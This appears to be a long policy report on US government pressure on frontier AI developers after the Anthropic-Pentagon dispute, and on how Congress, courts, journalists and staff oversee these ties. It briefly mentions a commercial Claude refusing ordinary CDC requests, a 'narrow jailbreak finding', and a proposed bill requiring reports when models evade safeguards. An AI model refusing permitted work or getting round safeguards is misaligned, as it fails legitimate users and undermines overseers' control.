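Two episodes gave officials concrete reasons for this worry. Michael recalled that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. Then an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, which media reports in the court record identified as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic described this as a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon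 that the company had no objection to that use. Still, a commander could reasonably wonder whether the company would object to a future one.

The Pentagon also cannot easily solve the problem by testing the models. Huamani (2026) reports in *Judge* that a government lawyer told Lin AI models are too "enormous and opaque" to evaluate as the government would a piece of hardware. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a critical supplier creates by keeping control over lawful uses.

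Anthropic's case begins with a company's ordinary right to decide what it sells and on what terms. The Pentagon had used Claude under the same two restrictions for about two years, and had other suppliers willing to accept its new terms. Anthropic also knew Claude's weaknesses better than the Pentagon did. Few people would say that a maker of aircraft parts was claiming a veto over the air force by warning that a part would fail above a certain speed.

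A separate, constitutional argument is that a government may not punish a company for criticizing official policy, even if it may stop buying from that company. Otherwise, suppliers with the most technical knowledge would have the most reason to keep quiet. The industry group CCIA warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain about where they stand.

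The principle that elected officials should control the armed forces justifies ending Anthropic's contract. It may also justify keeping Claude out of contractors' weapons systems, since otherwise the same disagreement could arise again through a subcontractor. It doesn't justify forbidding a company that makes army boots from using Claude to answer customers' emails, as Hegseth's announcement did. The armed forces kept using Claude to choose targets in Iran, which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

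### Contracts, compulsion and export controls

**Ending a contract** is the easiest kind of pressure to defend in court. The government can usually end a federal contract for its own convenience if it pays for the work done and some of the costs of stopping. According to MeriTalk, Michael said in June that the Pentagon had moved about two-thirds of its Anthropic-based systems to competitors. NSPM-11, from the same month, requires agencies to end some contracts.

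Losing a $200 million contract would have hurt Anthropic much less than the wider measures. Anthropic told the court that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and more than 100 business customers contacted the company because they were worried about being associated with it. A company can therefore lose a lot of business before a judge rules.

The **Defense Production Act**, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president require companies to accept orders needed for national defense and fill them before other work. In 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that used the law's information-gathering powers to make developers report safety tests on their most powerful models. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

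Hegseth threatened to use the law but never did, so no court has decided whether it can override a usage policy. The Commerce Department's rules let a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's "regularly established terms of sale" or if the order is for a product the supplier doesn't provide. Anthropic could have argued that its two restrictions were established terms. The government could have replied that the restrictions were individually negotiated, and that it wanted the same Claude with two sentences removed from the contract. Ordering Anthropic to retrain Claude to stop refusing certain requests would have been a larger demand and harder to defend, because the company would have had to create something new.

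**Export controls.** In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. It gradually restored them after negotiations, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026). OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 around the same time, after talks with officials.

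The main export-control law, from 2018, lets the Commerce Department require licenses for technology that could threaten national security. The department can impose a requirement on a single company by letter, without publishing a rule. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export. But the department had traditionally treated using software over the internet differently from receiving a copy, and Anthropic's customers never receive Claude's weights. In August, senators were still asking what legal authority the government had relied on.

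The order was powerful partly because a company would find it hard to challenge in court. The 2018 export law exempts most decisions made under it from the general statute on challenging federal agencies, the statute Anthropic used successfully in California. A company could still bring constitutional claims, but these take time, and a company whose main product is offline has a strong reason to negotiate instead.

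There was a real security argument for the order, because Mythos 5 was exceptionally good at hacking and a foreign intelligence service could have opened an account as easily as anyone else. Yet nationality is a poor guide to danger. The order kept out security staff at a Canadian hospital but would have let in an American criminal. Many AI researchers in the United States are foreign citizens, so a similar order covering a developer's own staff could remove some of the people who test its models.

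### Directors, reservists and advisers

Governments can also influence a company through people with ties to both. These ties are usually public, so they are easy to list, but their effects are much harder to establish.

Paul Nakasone, a retired general, led the NSA until February 2024 and joined OpenAI's board that June. He also joined the company's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. OpenAI said it wanted his expertise in cybersecurity. This is plausible, since few people know more about how foreign spies break into companies. A former NSA director might also be more sympathetic to the agency's requests, or quicker to notice an improper one. Edward Snowden, who exposed the agency's mass surveillance in 2013, called the appointment a betrayal of the public. But nobody has shown that Nakasone passed information to the NSA or changed a safety decision on its behalf.

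In June 2025 the Army Reserve commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in a new unit, Detachment 201. They were Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer; Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer; Shyam Sankar of Palantir; and Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's head of research. The Army wanted part-time advice on adopting technology and said the officers wouldn't work on matters involving their own companies.

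An executive who is also an Army officer has a duty to both the company and the Army, and recusal from contracts doesn't remove either duty. Weil helped decide which products OpenAI built, and knowing what the Army wanted could have affected those decisions even if nobody discussed a contract. The Army could also have come to prefer the kind of product its advisers knew. No public evidence shows that any of the four gave the Army special access to a model or weakened a safeguard for it.

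Anthropic created a national security advisory council in August 2025, whose members included a former deputy director of the CIA and a former acting defense secretary. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust also appointed Richard Fontaine, a former National Security Council official, as a trustee that year. Former officials can explain how agencies work and help a company win contracts. They may also make its leaders more likely to see a military request as reasonable. But Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms six months after creating the council, so hiring former officials evidently doesn't guarantee that a company will comply with the government or be protected from pressure by it.

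Staff vetting gives the government more formal influence. A developer can't do classified work unless the government clears its facility, certain senior managers and each employee involved. An agency can also withdraw a clearance, and judges have rarely reviewed the merits of such decisions since a 1988 Supreme Court ruling. In principle, officials could use this power to remove a safety researcher they found troublesome from a classified project, and say little about why. There is no known case of this at a frontier developer.

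Some people want vetting to go much further. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI safety researcher, argued that protecting the most advanced models from China would eventually require clearances and constant monitoring of staff. These measures would make theft harder, but they would also let the government decide who could work on AI safety, including on projects unrelated to the military.

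### Secret demands for data

A government can demand information from a company and forbid it to tell anyone. In the United States, the FBI can use a national security letter to get basic customer and billing records from communications providers without a judge's approval. These letters usually come with a gag order. In most criminal cases, investigators need a warrant to get the content of messages. In October 2025 Forbes reported the first known federal warrant for data about a ChatGPT user, in a child abuse investigation.

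Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is the best-known power for intelligence agencies. The version Congress renewed in April 2024 let them order providers to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each person. A court approves the general rules instead. Congress also extended the law to more kinds of company, and a developer that stores customers' conversations could well be covered. A company that receives such an order can challenge it only in a secret court.

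In 2007, Yahoo went to court to challenge government demands for user data under a forerunner of Section 702. It lost, and the government threatened to fine it $250,000 a day if it didn't comply. The public learned about the threat in 2014. An AI developer today could be in the same position, and most of its staff wouldn't know.

Some governments can also order a company to change its product. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act lets the government issue secret notices that require companies to keep or build the ability to hand over data. The Washington Post reported in February 2025 that Britain had used one to demand access to Apple customers' encrypted backups, and Apple then withdrew its strongest backup encryption in Britain. A notice to an AI developer might demand access to stored conversations.

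Using surveillance law to obtain a model's weights or plant a hidden behavior in a model would be a much bigger step. These laws deal with communications and probably don't extend that far. Nobody has shown that any government has tried this. Secrecy makes the lack of evidence less reassuring than usual, but secrecy isn't evidence that it happened.

Such powers create a dilemma for safety teams. To catch misuse spread over many sessions, staff need to store and search conversations, but a government could demand any record they keep. Deleting records sooner protects customers' privacy but makes patterns of misuse harder to find.

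### Foreign intelligence services

Foreign governments have strong reasons to spy on frontier developers, since stealing a model is far cheaper than training one. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that American agencies had not kept up with China's efforts to steal technology.

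In the clearest criminal case, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets in January 2026. Ding had copied thousands of pages about Google's AI supercomputers while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. The files described chips and data centers but didn't include a model's weights.

Other cases are less certain. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of its technology. OpenAI told its staff but not the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities by collecting its answers. That is evidence of copying by companies, but it doesn't establish that an intelligence service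 directed them. No developer has publicly confirmed that a foreign government stole the weights of a frontier model.

A foreign intelligence service could also recruit an employee, or threaten an employee's relatives in their home country. Developers have to guard against this without treating everyone born in China as a suspect, which would be unfair and would drive away many of the field's best researchers. Warnings about security can be unwelcome inside a company. Aschenbrenner said that OpenAI reprimanded him for sending the board a memo on its weak defenses against foreign spies, and later dismissed him. OpenAI said that it did not dismiss him for raising security concerns.

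### What pressure does to safety decisions

Anthropic objected to lethal autonomous warfare partly because it had evaluated its model and judged that the model would make too many mistakes. A safety team at another developer could easily reach the same conclusion about its own model, and would now know what happened when Anthropic's chief executive said so in public. The team might still write an honest report, but its managers could soften the summary, keep it from the customer or decide that military reliability wasn't the team's business.

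Ordinary safeguards can also cause trouble for developers. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nothing in the court record suggests malice or carelessness. But government lawyers repeatedly cited the refusals when defending the designation.

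The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes this problem worse. Suppose a safety team discovers that a model used by the Pentagon can be tricked into revealing how to make a nerve agent, and trains the next version to refuse a wider range of chemistry questions. Some military chemists then find the new version less useful. Under the majority's reading of "manipulate", the Pentagon could treat this change as a supply-chain risk, whatever the team's motive. The developer's lawyers might reasonably tell the team not to change the military version.

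Pressure can also make a company more careful. The June export order took two models offline within hours, faster than most safety teams could have managed. If officials had acted on a published test result and explained what Anthropic needed to fix, the order might have given more influence to staff who wanted a slower release. Because the standard was unclear, the order gave developers a reason to talk to the White House before a launch but little idea of which safeguards would be enough.

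No public evidence shows that a safety team has changed a test result to please a government. The best evidence of a wider effect comes from people who do such work. Lin's ruling cites 38 employees of major AI companies, who warned that the measures against Anthropic would discourage professional debate about catastrophic misuse. Staff from OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, also filed a brief in Washington supporting Anthropic, even though their employers stood to win the business Anthropic had lost.

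## How Congress, courts, journalists and staff examine these ties

Most of the people who examined the military's ties with AI developers in 2026 could not compel answers. Individual lawmakers, reporters and the companies' own employees mainly have to ask, publish or protest, whereas a congressional committee can issue a subpoena and a judge can order an agency to hand over records.

### Letters from Congress

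Any member of Congress can write to an agency, but the agency usually has no legal duty to reply. A subpoena normally needs the support of a committee's chair or a majority of its members. Republicans controlled the committees in 2026, so Democrats could request information but not compel it. Committees can also question officials at hearings, though officials asked in public about classified work usually offer to answer in private.

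Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to two White House officials on June 26 about the pause in CAISI's public reports. He praised the NSA's expertise but asked the officials to let CAISI work alongside the agency and, "to the extent possible", publish its research. He included no list of questions and set no deadline. The pause on reports about American models seems to have continued.

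Rep. Ro Khanna is the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with competition from China. In an August 13 letter (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026), he asked the commerce secretary to explain by September 1 why CAISI had lost two directors, removed documents about its testing agreements and stopped publishing some assessments.

Khanna also pointed out that CAISI had reportedly left findings on whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points out of its latest published evaluations. In its AI Action Plan, the administration had instructed the center to study this question. The omission is weak evidence against the theory that officials publish whatever makes Chinese models look bad.

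Democratic senators Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Chris Coons and Mark Kelly sent the most searching letter on August 3. The version from the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) adds details about the export order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials issued the order on June 12, citing an undisclosed security concern. That concern was later described as a "narrow jailbreak finding", meaning a limited way around the models' safeguards. The two sides negotiated privately for 18 days. Some trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 on June 26, and the department lifted the controls on June 30. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees inside the United States, including any on its safety team.

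The senators asked nine questions, including which laws officials would rely on, who would make the decisions and how a company could contest them. They also asked about changes to a model that officials request informally, perhaps while hinting at an export order, and how officials record those requests. That question deserved more attention than it got, because if an official asks for a change by phone and nobody writes it down, an auditor or judge may later find no record of it.

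The senators asked for an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. *Dem senators criticize Trump administration decisionmaking on AI security risks* (CyberScoop, 2026) reported that none of the recipients immediately responded to a request for comment. The testing framework was still unpublished after the deadline, so the senators' question about public standards had no public answer. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that officials and companies were secretly working on further safety measures.

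CyberScoop noted that 15 state attorneys general had also asked OpenAI for more information about the Hugging Face break-in. Attorneys general can often follow such a request with a legal demand for documents, which gives them more power over a company than a single senator has.

In late October, two senior House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, asked President Trump for a closed-door briefing on how he and the armed forces use AI chatbots. *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported that the two Democrats wanted to know about contracts, security, record-keeping and past incidents, and set a deadline of November 11. They were reacting partly to press reports that Trump had spent hours talking to xAI's Grok in December 2025 and had asked it how Venezuelans would respond to the capture of Nicolás Maduro.

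Raskin and Garcia also cited the strike on an Iranian school, which they said killed 123 children, and a case in which American forces prepared to intercept a ship they had misidentified. They presented both as misuse of AI, but qualified the claim about the school with "if". That caution was justified, because Amodei has admitted he doesn't know what part Claude played in the strike.

The two lawmakers argue that the president's prompts and the chatbot's answers are official records. The National Archives takes a similar view of AI output that agency officials rely on to make decisions, but it lets each agency judge which chats are important enough to keep. People investigating a bad decision could therefore find that someone has already deleted the relevant chat.

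### Reporting laws and the annual defense bill

A reporting law is more dependable than a letter because it works even when nobody in Congress thinks to ask. Congress usually puts such rules for the Pentagon in the annual National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) traces how these rules have grown.

Since the 2024 act, the Pentagon has had to brief the defense committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. The 2025 act added yearly reports, through 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves and deploys. Under the 2026 act, the Pentagon must also notify the committees within 30 days of waiving the directive, giving its reasons and describing the weapon. The notice must be unclassified but can have a classified annex. Congress should therefore hear about the rewrite of the directive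 that President Trump ordered in June once the Pentagon finishes it, even if the public doesn't. But nobody has to tell the committees if a waiver lasts longer than planned.

The 2026 act also requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems. The Pentagon has until June 2027 to finish its assessment method and until January 2028 to finish the assessments, by which time developers will have replaced most of today's models. The requirement covers only systems with at least 500 users a year and exempts those used only for research and testing. Basumallik and colleagues worry that this excludes the highest-stakes cases, since the most powerful systems may have very few users. The requirement probably wouldn't cover a small NSA team's experiments with Mythos.

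Another provision requires a committee of senior officials to prepare the Pentagon for much more advanced AI. The committee was due to be set up by April 1, 2026. At the end of June there was no public sign of it, though the law doesn't require the Pentagon to announce it. The committee has no staff or budget of its own, and its report to Congress is due on January 31, 2027.

For the 2027 act, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed much stricter rules. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that autonomous weapons would need a way for people to intervene or shut them down, and would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would log failures and near misses in a central repository, and AI could not decide to launch a nuclear weapon. The draft would also ban using AI to monitor, track, profile or target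 people in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). This ban is close to one of the two limits that led to Anthropic losing its contract, though Liang notes that other Democratic bills were more specific about surveillance.

The rule on target records may matter most for later scrutiny. Without such records, anyone investigating a strike like the one on the school would have to rely on what the people involved remember about a model's advice. But the draft gives much of the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

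The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon. It would give officials a year to update the weapons policy. The House Armed Services Committee's section list also includes a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Senator Elissa Slotkin voted against the whole Senate bill over its $1.15 trillion budget and the war in Iran, but claimed credit for its "first-ever guardrails" on military AI (Office of Senator Elissa Slotkin, *Slotkin Statement on Voting No in the Armed Services Committee*, 2026). On December 8, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text negotiated between the two chambers. Such negotiations often change or drop provisions from the drafts.

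In October, Jim Banks, a Republican, and Gillibrand proposed a separate Senate bill, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which would make the Pentagon's suppliers report more. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that it would apply mainly to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. They would have to disclose who can access their models' weights, how they protect those weights, and any cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without instructions. They would have to report the theft of weights or a similar incident within 72 hours of discovering it, and a serious flaw or worrying model behavior within seven days of realizing it was serious. Every 90 days, they would have to certify that their information was still complete and accurate.

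OpenAI, which has a contract worth up to $200 million, would probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in under these rules. The bill would give the Pentagon more information about its suppliers, but Congress and the public would learn little from it about what the Pentagon does with the models.

### Auditors who can see secrets

Large federal agencies each have an inspector general, who audits the agency and reports to both its head and Congress. Inspectors general can open inquiries themselves, often after a tip from an employee or a request from lawmakers. The Pentagon's inspector general can read classified records and subpoena contractors' documents, so the office could compare a developer's contract with the military's logs of how people used the model, which is almost impossible for anyone outside government. In 2022 the office published a review of how officials had monitored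 the contracts for Project Maven, the program that began by using AI to analyze drone footage.

The defense secretary can block an inquiry by the Pentagon's inspector general that touches on intelligence or operational plans, but has to explain the decision to Congress. Inspectors general also depend on the cooperation of senior officials. In 2025, at the request of the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee, the Pentagon's office investigated Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's use of the Signal messaging app to discuss air strikes in Yemen. Hegseth declined an interview and sent a written statement instead. The office found that he had broken Pentagon policy. President Trump had dismissed the previous Pentagon inspector general that January, along with more than a dozen others. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but didn't reinstate anyone, so the current inspectors general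 know that they can lose their jobs too.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the executive branch for Congress, usually because a committee requests it or a law requires it. In June 2023 it found that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance on buying AI, although the Pentagon had counted at least 685 AI projects two years earlier. GAO can sue an agency that withholds records, except records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence, which include much of the NSA's work.

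The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board seems well placed to examine whether an agency is using AI to search Americans' messages, because Congress set it up to review counterterrorism programs and it has the right to see classified records. In 2014 it reported that the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records had not made a concrete difference in any counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. In 2024 it held a public forum on AI in counterterrorism. But its remit doesn't cover most military uses or the testing of unreleased models, and it can subpoena a company only through the attorney general. In January 2025 President Trump removed its three Democratic members, which left it with one member and no quorum.

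### What freedom-of-information requests have produced

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request a federal agency's records and sue if the agency refuses or takes too long. The act covers AI companies' contracts with agencies, but not the companies themselves. Its best result so far on military AI is a set of more than 400 pages about the Pentagon's July 2025 deals with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The Intercept had to sue to get them, with help from the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and described them in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

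The contracts show that, besides selling the Pentagon software, all four companies agreed to advise it on AI strategy, brief it on how their models perform and where the technology is going, and take part in simulated crises. In return, officials could brief the companies on military missions, threats and plans. The aim was to refine the companies' models for areas such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and "autonomous systems".

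Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher, told The Intercept that this language casts doubt on the limits Anthropic and OpenAI say they place on military use. The language shows close cooperation, but it's weaker evidence of a broken promise. "Autonomous systems" could mean a drone that chooses its own targets or one that carries supplies, and the released text doesn't specify which.

The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of coming models, so that the Pentagon could avoid "strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, sees a conflict of interest, because the companies would be judging the dangers of their own products. Khlaaf is right that the Pentagon shouldn't rely on these forecasts alone, but it would be foolish not to ask for them, since a developer's staff know about a new model months before anyone else.

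A February 27, 2026 amendment to OpenAI's contract lets the company's engineers work at military commands, including those that run operations. The government completely blacked out the amendment's "System Oversight" section, which may be the most important part for judging OpenAI's claim that it can verify how the Pentagon uses its models. The documents released for Google and xAI have no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for their classified-network agreements, so it's too early to conclude that those companies have no oversight.

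In two other documents, the Pentagon asked OpenAI to minimize how often its model refused military requests. The Pentagon and OpenAI said these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract had no such term. Only the full contract could confirm this. The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over copyright, so it isn't a neutral observer of the company, but the documents came from the government.

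Setty (2026), in *Federal Agencies Hit With FOIA Suit Over Palantir Records*, reported in April that a transparency group had sued several agencies for records of their dealings with Palantir, whose platforms have made Claude available on military networks. Agencies can withhold classified material and trade secrets, and they sometimes refuse even to confirm that a record exists. A 1959 law also lets the NSA keep almost anything about its activities secret.

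### What lawsuits reveal

A lawsuit can force the government to explain its actions in writing, but only someone with a concrete injury can bring one. Anthropic easily qualified because it had lost contracts and customers. Its cases made public the internal Pentagon memo behind the supply-chain designation, the emails between the two sides, and Anthropic's admission that it can't see or switch off installed copies of Claude.

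Anthropic's complaint, excerpted in *Anthropic sues over supply chain risk designation*, disclosed that the company had already changed its usage restrictions to suit the Pentagon. Newsday reported that military users could do things with Claude that civilians couldn't. So the published usage policy did not fully describe what the armed forces could do with the model.

A person who only suspects that an agency is using AI to search their messages would have a much harder time in court. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge that lawyers, journalists and human rights groups had brought against warrantless surveillance, because they couldn't prove that the government had intercepted their communications, and the proof was secret. Even when a case goes ahead, the government can claim that the evidence is a state secret. A judge who agrees can exclude the evidence, and may have to dismiss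 the case if it can't proceed without that evidence.

Companies also choose what to sue over. Anthropic had good reason to publicize the Pentagon's demands, but a developer that had quietly accepted the same demands would have no motive to challenge them in court.

### Journalists, Microsoft and the Israeli phone calls

Reporters can investigate without anyone's permission, but they can't compel people to talk. Much of what the public knows about CAISI's pause, OpenAI's exit agreements and the NSA's use of Mythos came from people who chose to talk to them. American courts almost never stop a newspaper from publishing secrets, though an official who leaks them can go to prison. Reporting on the Pentagon has become harder since October 2025, when most major news organizations gave up their press passes there rather than accept new limits on gathering information.

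Reporting based on anonymous sources can tell the public roughly what an agreement says without giving its wording. When the Pentagon announced its classified AI agreements in May 2026, Whitford (2026), in *US DoD enters agreements with frontier AI companies amid Anthropic fight*, cited one unnamed source for an important term, that the Pentagon would follow its existing policies on autonomous weapons and respect Americans' constitutional rights. Without the wording, outsiders can't tell whether a later policy could loosen the limits, the same doubt they have about OpenAI's contract.

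Reporting can still change what a company does. In May 2025, after employee protests and reports about its work for the Israeli military, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that its cloud and AI services had harmed people in Gaza, or that Israel's defense ministry had broken the company's terms. Microsoft had reviewed the matter internally and hired an outside firm, and the two had interviewed dozens of employees. The company acknowledged that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own computers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

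On August 6 the Guardian, working with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing huge numbers of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft, whose terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, hired the law firm Covington & Burling nine days later to review the matter again.

On September 25 Microsoft cut off some of the ministry's accounts. Its president, Brad Smith, said the company had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's story, including the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands, according to Globes' *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure*. *Israel/OPT* (Davies and Abraham, 2025) reported that Microsoft had told Israeli officials that Unit 8200 had violated the company's terms of service.

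Microsoft's first review had lasted months and found nothing, though some of the evidence was in the company's own records. Smith said the second review relied on business records, such as accounts and emails, and didn't read any of the customer's files. The difference was that the reporters' sources had told Microsoft which customer to examine and what to look for. A company conducting a general review of itself can honestly miss a violation that it could find in weeks with a precise allegation.

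Microsoft's decision to stop providing the service couldn't end the surveillance. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data off Microsoft's servers soon after the first story and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Amnesty International noted that Microsoft continued to supply the ministry with other products, including for security and military purposes.

This would be harder to repeat with the Pentagon. Unit 8200 used a commercial cloud, so the supplier had billing and storage records, but a developer has very few records of how its model is used inside a closed military network. Microsoft was also refusing a foreign government, and an American company that refused its own would have to consider what happened to Anthropic.

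### Protest by employees

Employees can't compel their company to do anything, but they can be hard to replace. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter opposing its work on Project Maven, and around a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in 2025, when the military market was much larger and other companies were already in it.

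More recent protesters have been punished more harshly. Google dismissed dozens of employees in 2024 after sit-ins over a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Microsoft employees and outside activists had campaigned against the Azure contracts, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Restricts Israel Defense Ministry’s Azure Access After Surveillance Report*. Microsoft fired four employees in August 2025 after protests that included a sit-in at Smith's office, and withdrew the services a month later. The protests probably made the issue harder to ignore, but the timing suggests that the Guardian's evidence mattered more.

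In March 2026 a robotics manager at OpenAI resigned over the company's Pentagon deal, according to an AFP report carried by Space War (2026). The OpenAI and Google researchers who supported Anthropic in court questioned whether existing AI systems were safe and reliable enough for some of the disputed uses, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label*. This was useful evidence because it came from technical staff at rival companies, and they didn't have to reveal anything confidential to give it.

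OpenAI added its clause on surveillance of Americans three days after announcing the deal, while staff, users and outside lawyers were all criticizing the company. Altman later called the deal "definitely rushed". Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the change was due to its employees.

Secrecy limits protest in a simple way, because employees can object only to work they know about.

### What a citizen can learn about pre-release testing

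Executive Order 14409 set up a process in June 2026 for developers to give the US government unreleased models. It is a good test of whether a citizen can find out what happens when they do, because the White House describes the process as voluntary and much of it isn't classified.

| Question | What is known | Status |
|---|---|---|
| What is the legal basis? | The executive order, which authorizes no mandatory license | Public |
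| How long does the government get? | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | Public |
| What are the detailed rules? | A secure environment, access logs and limits on which employees can use the model | Reported from unnamed sources |
| Who takes part? | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreements with CAISI | Public |
| | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the new framework | Reported from unnamed sources |
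| | The full list of companies that give models to the NSA | Secret |
| Which models count? | Closed, state-of-the-art models that pose a national security risk | Reported from unnamed sources |
| | The hacking benchmark and the score that makes a model "covered" | Secret |
| What were the results? | CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, and has published some on Chinese models | Public |
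| | The NSA's scores, and CAISI's recent findings on American models | Secret |
| What happens to the model afterwards? | The order calls for restrictions on the government's use of it | Public |
| | The restrictions themselves, and whether any agency has kept or used a model | Secret |

A citizen can therefore learn that a process exists and roughly how it works, but not whether it has ever found anything or changed a release. The framework is easier to get than the benchmark score because it is unclassified, so a judge could order its release in Protect Democracy's lawsuit. The score is classified, and judges rarely overrule the government on classification.

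A developer's system card may also mention government testing, and UK AISI's reports provide some of the missing information. It is hardest to learn what happens to a model after testing. The closest evidence is the reporting on the NSA's experiments with Mythos, but that reporting didn't establish that the agency had received the model through a testing program.

Members of the congressional intelligence committees are in a better position than a private citizen to ask whether the NSA has used a model it received for testing, because the law requires agencies to keep them "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. They generally couldn't tell the public the answer.

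### Oversight in Britain

Britain gives more of this work to specialist bodies and less to the public. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, which has nine members from both houses, oversees GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. It can see secret documents, but ministers can withhold some of them. The prime minister can also have passages removed from its reports. In 2025 the committee complained that it had too few staff and that they belonged to the Cabinet Office, which is part of the government the committee is supposed to oversee.

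Britain also has an Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge whose office approves the most intrusive warrants and inspects how the agencies use them, with help from a panel of technical experts. The inspectors could ask GCHQ how it uses AI on intercepted messages. A person who suspects unlawful surveillance can complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal without first proving that it happened, whereas American plaintiffs failed in 2013 because they lacked such proof. The tribunal can examine secret evidence, though mostly in private, and an unsuccessful complainant may never learn whether any surveillance took place.

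The Commons Defence Committee and the National Audit Office, Britain's equivalent of GAO, can examine what the Ministry of Defence buys but have little power over American suppliers. When Mark Zuckerberg refused to appear before a Commons committee in 2018, it could not compel him to attend while he stayed abroad.

Britain's freedom-of-information law excludes GCHQ and any information it supplies to other departments. UK AISI is part of a government department, so the law covers it, but it can refuse requests on grounds of national security or commercial confidentiality. In March 2025 *New Scientist* used the law to obtain the questions that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had put to ChatGPT in his official role. Americans can't get President Trump's conversations with Grok through a similar request, because presidential records are closed to such requests until at least five years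 after a president leaves office.
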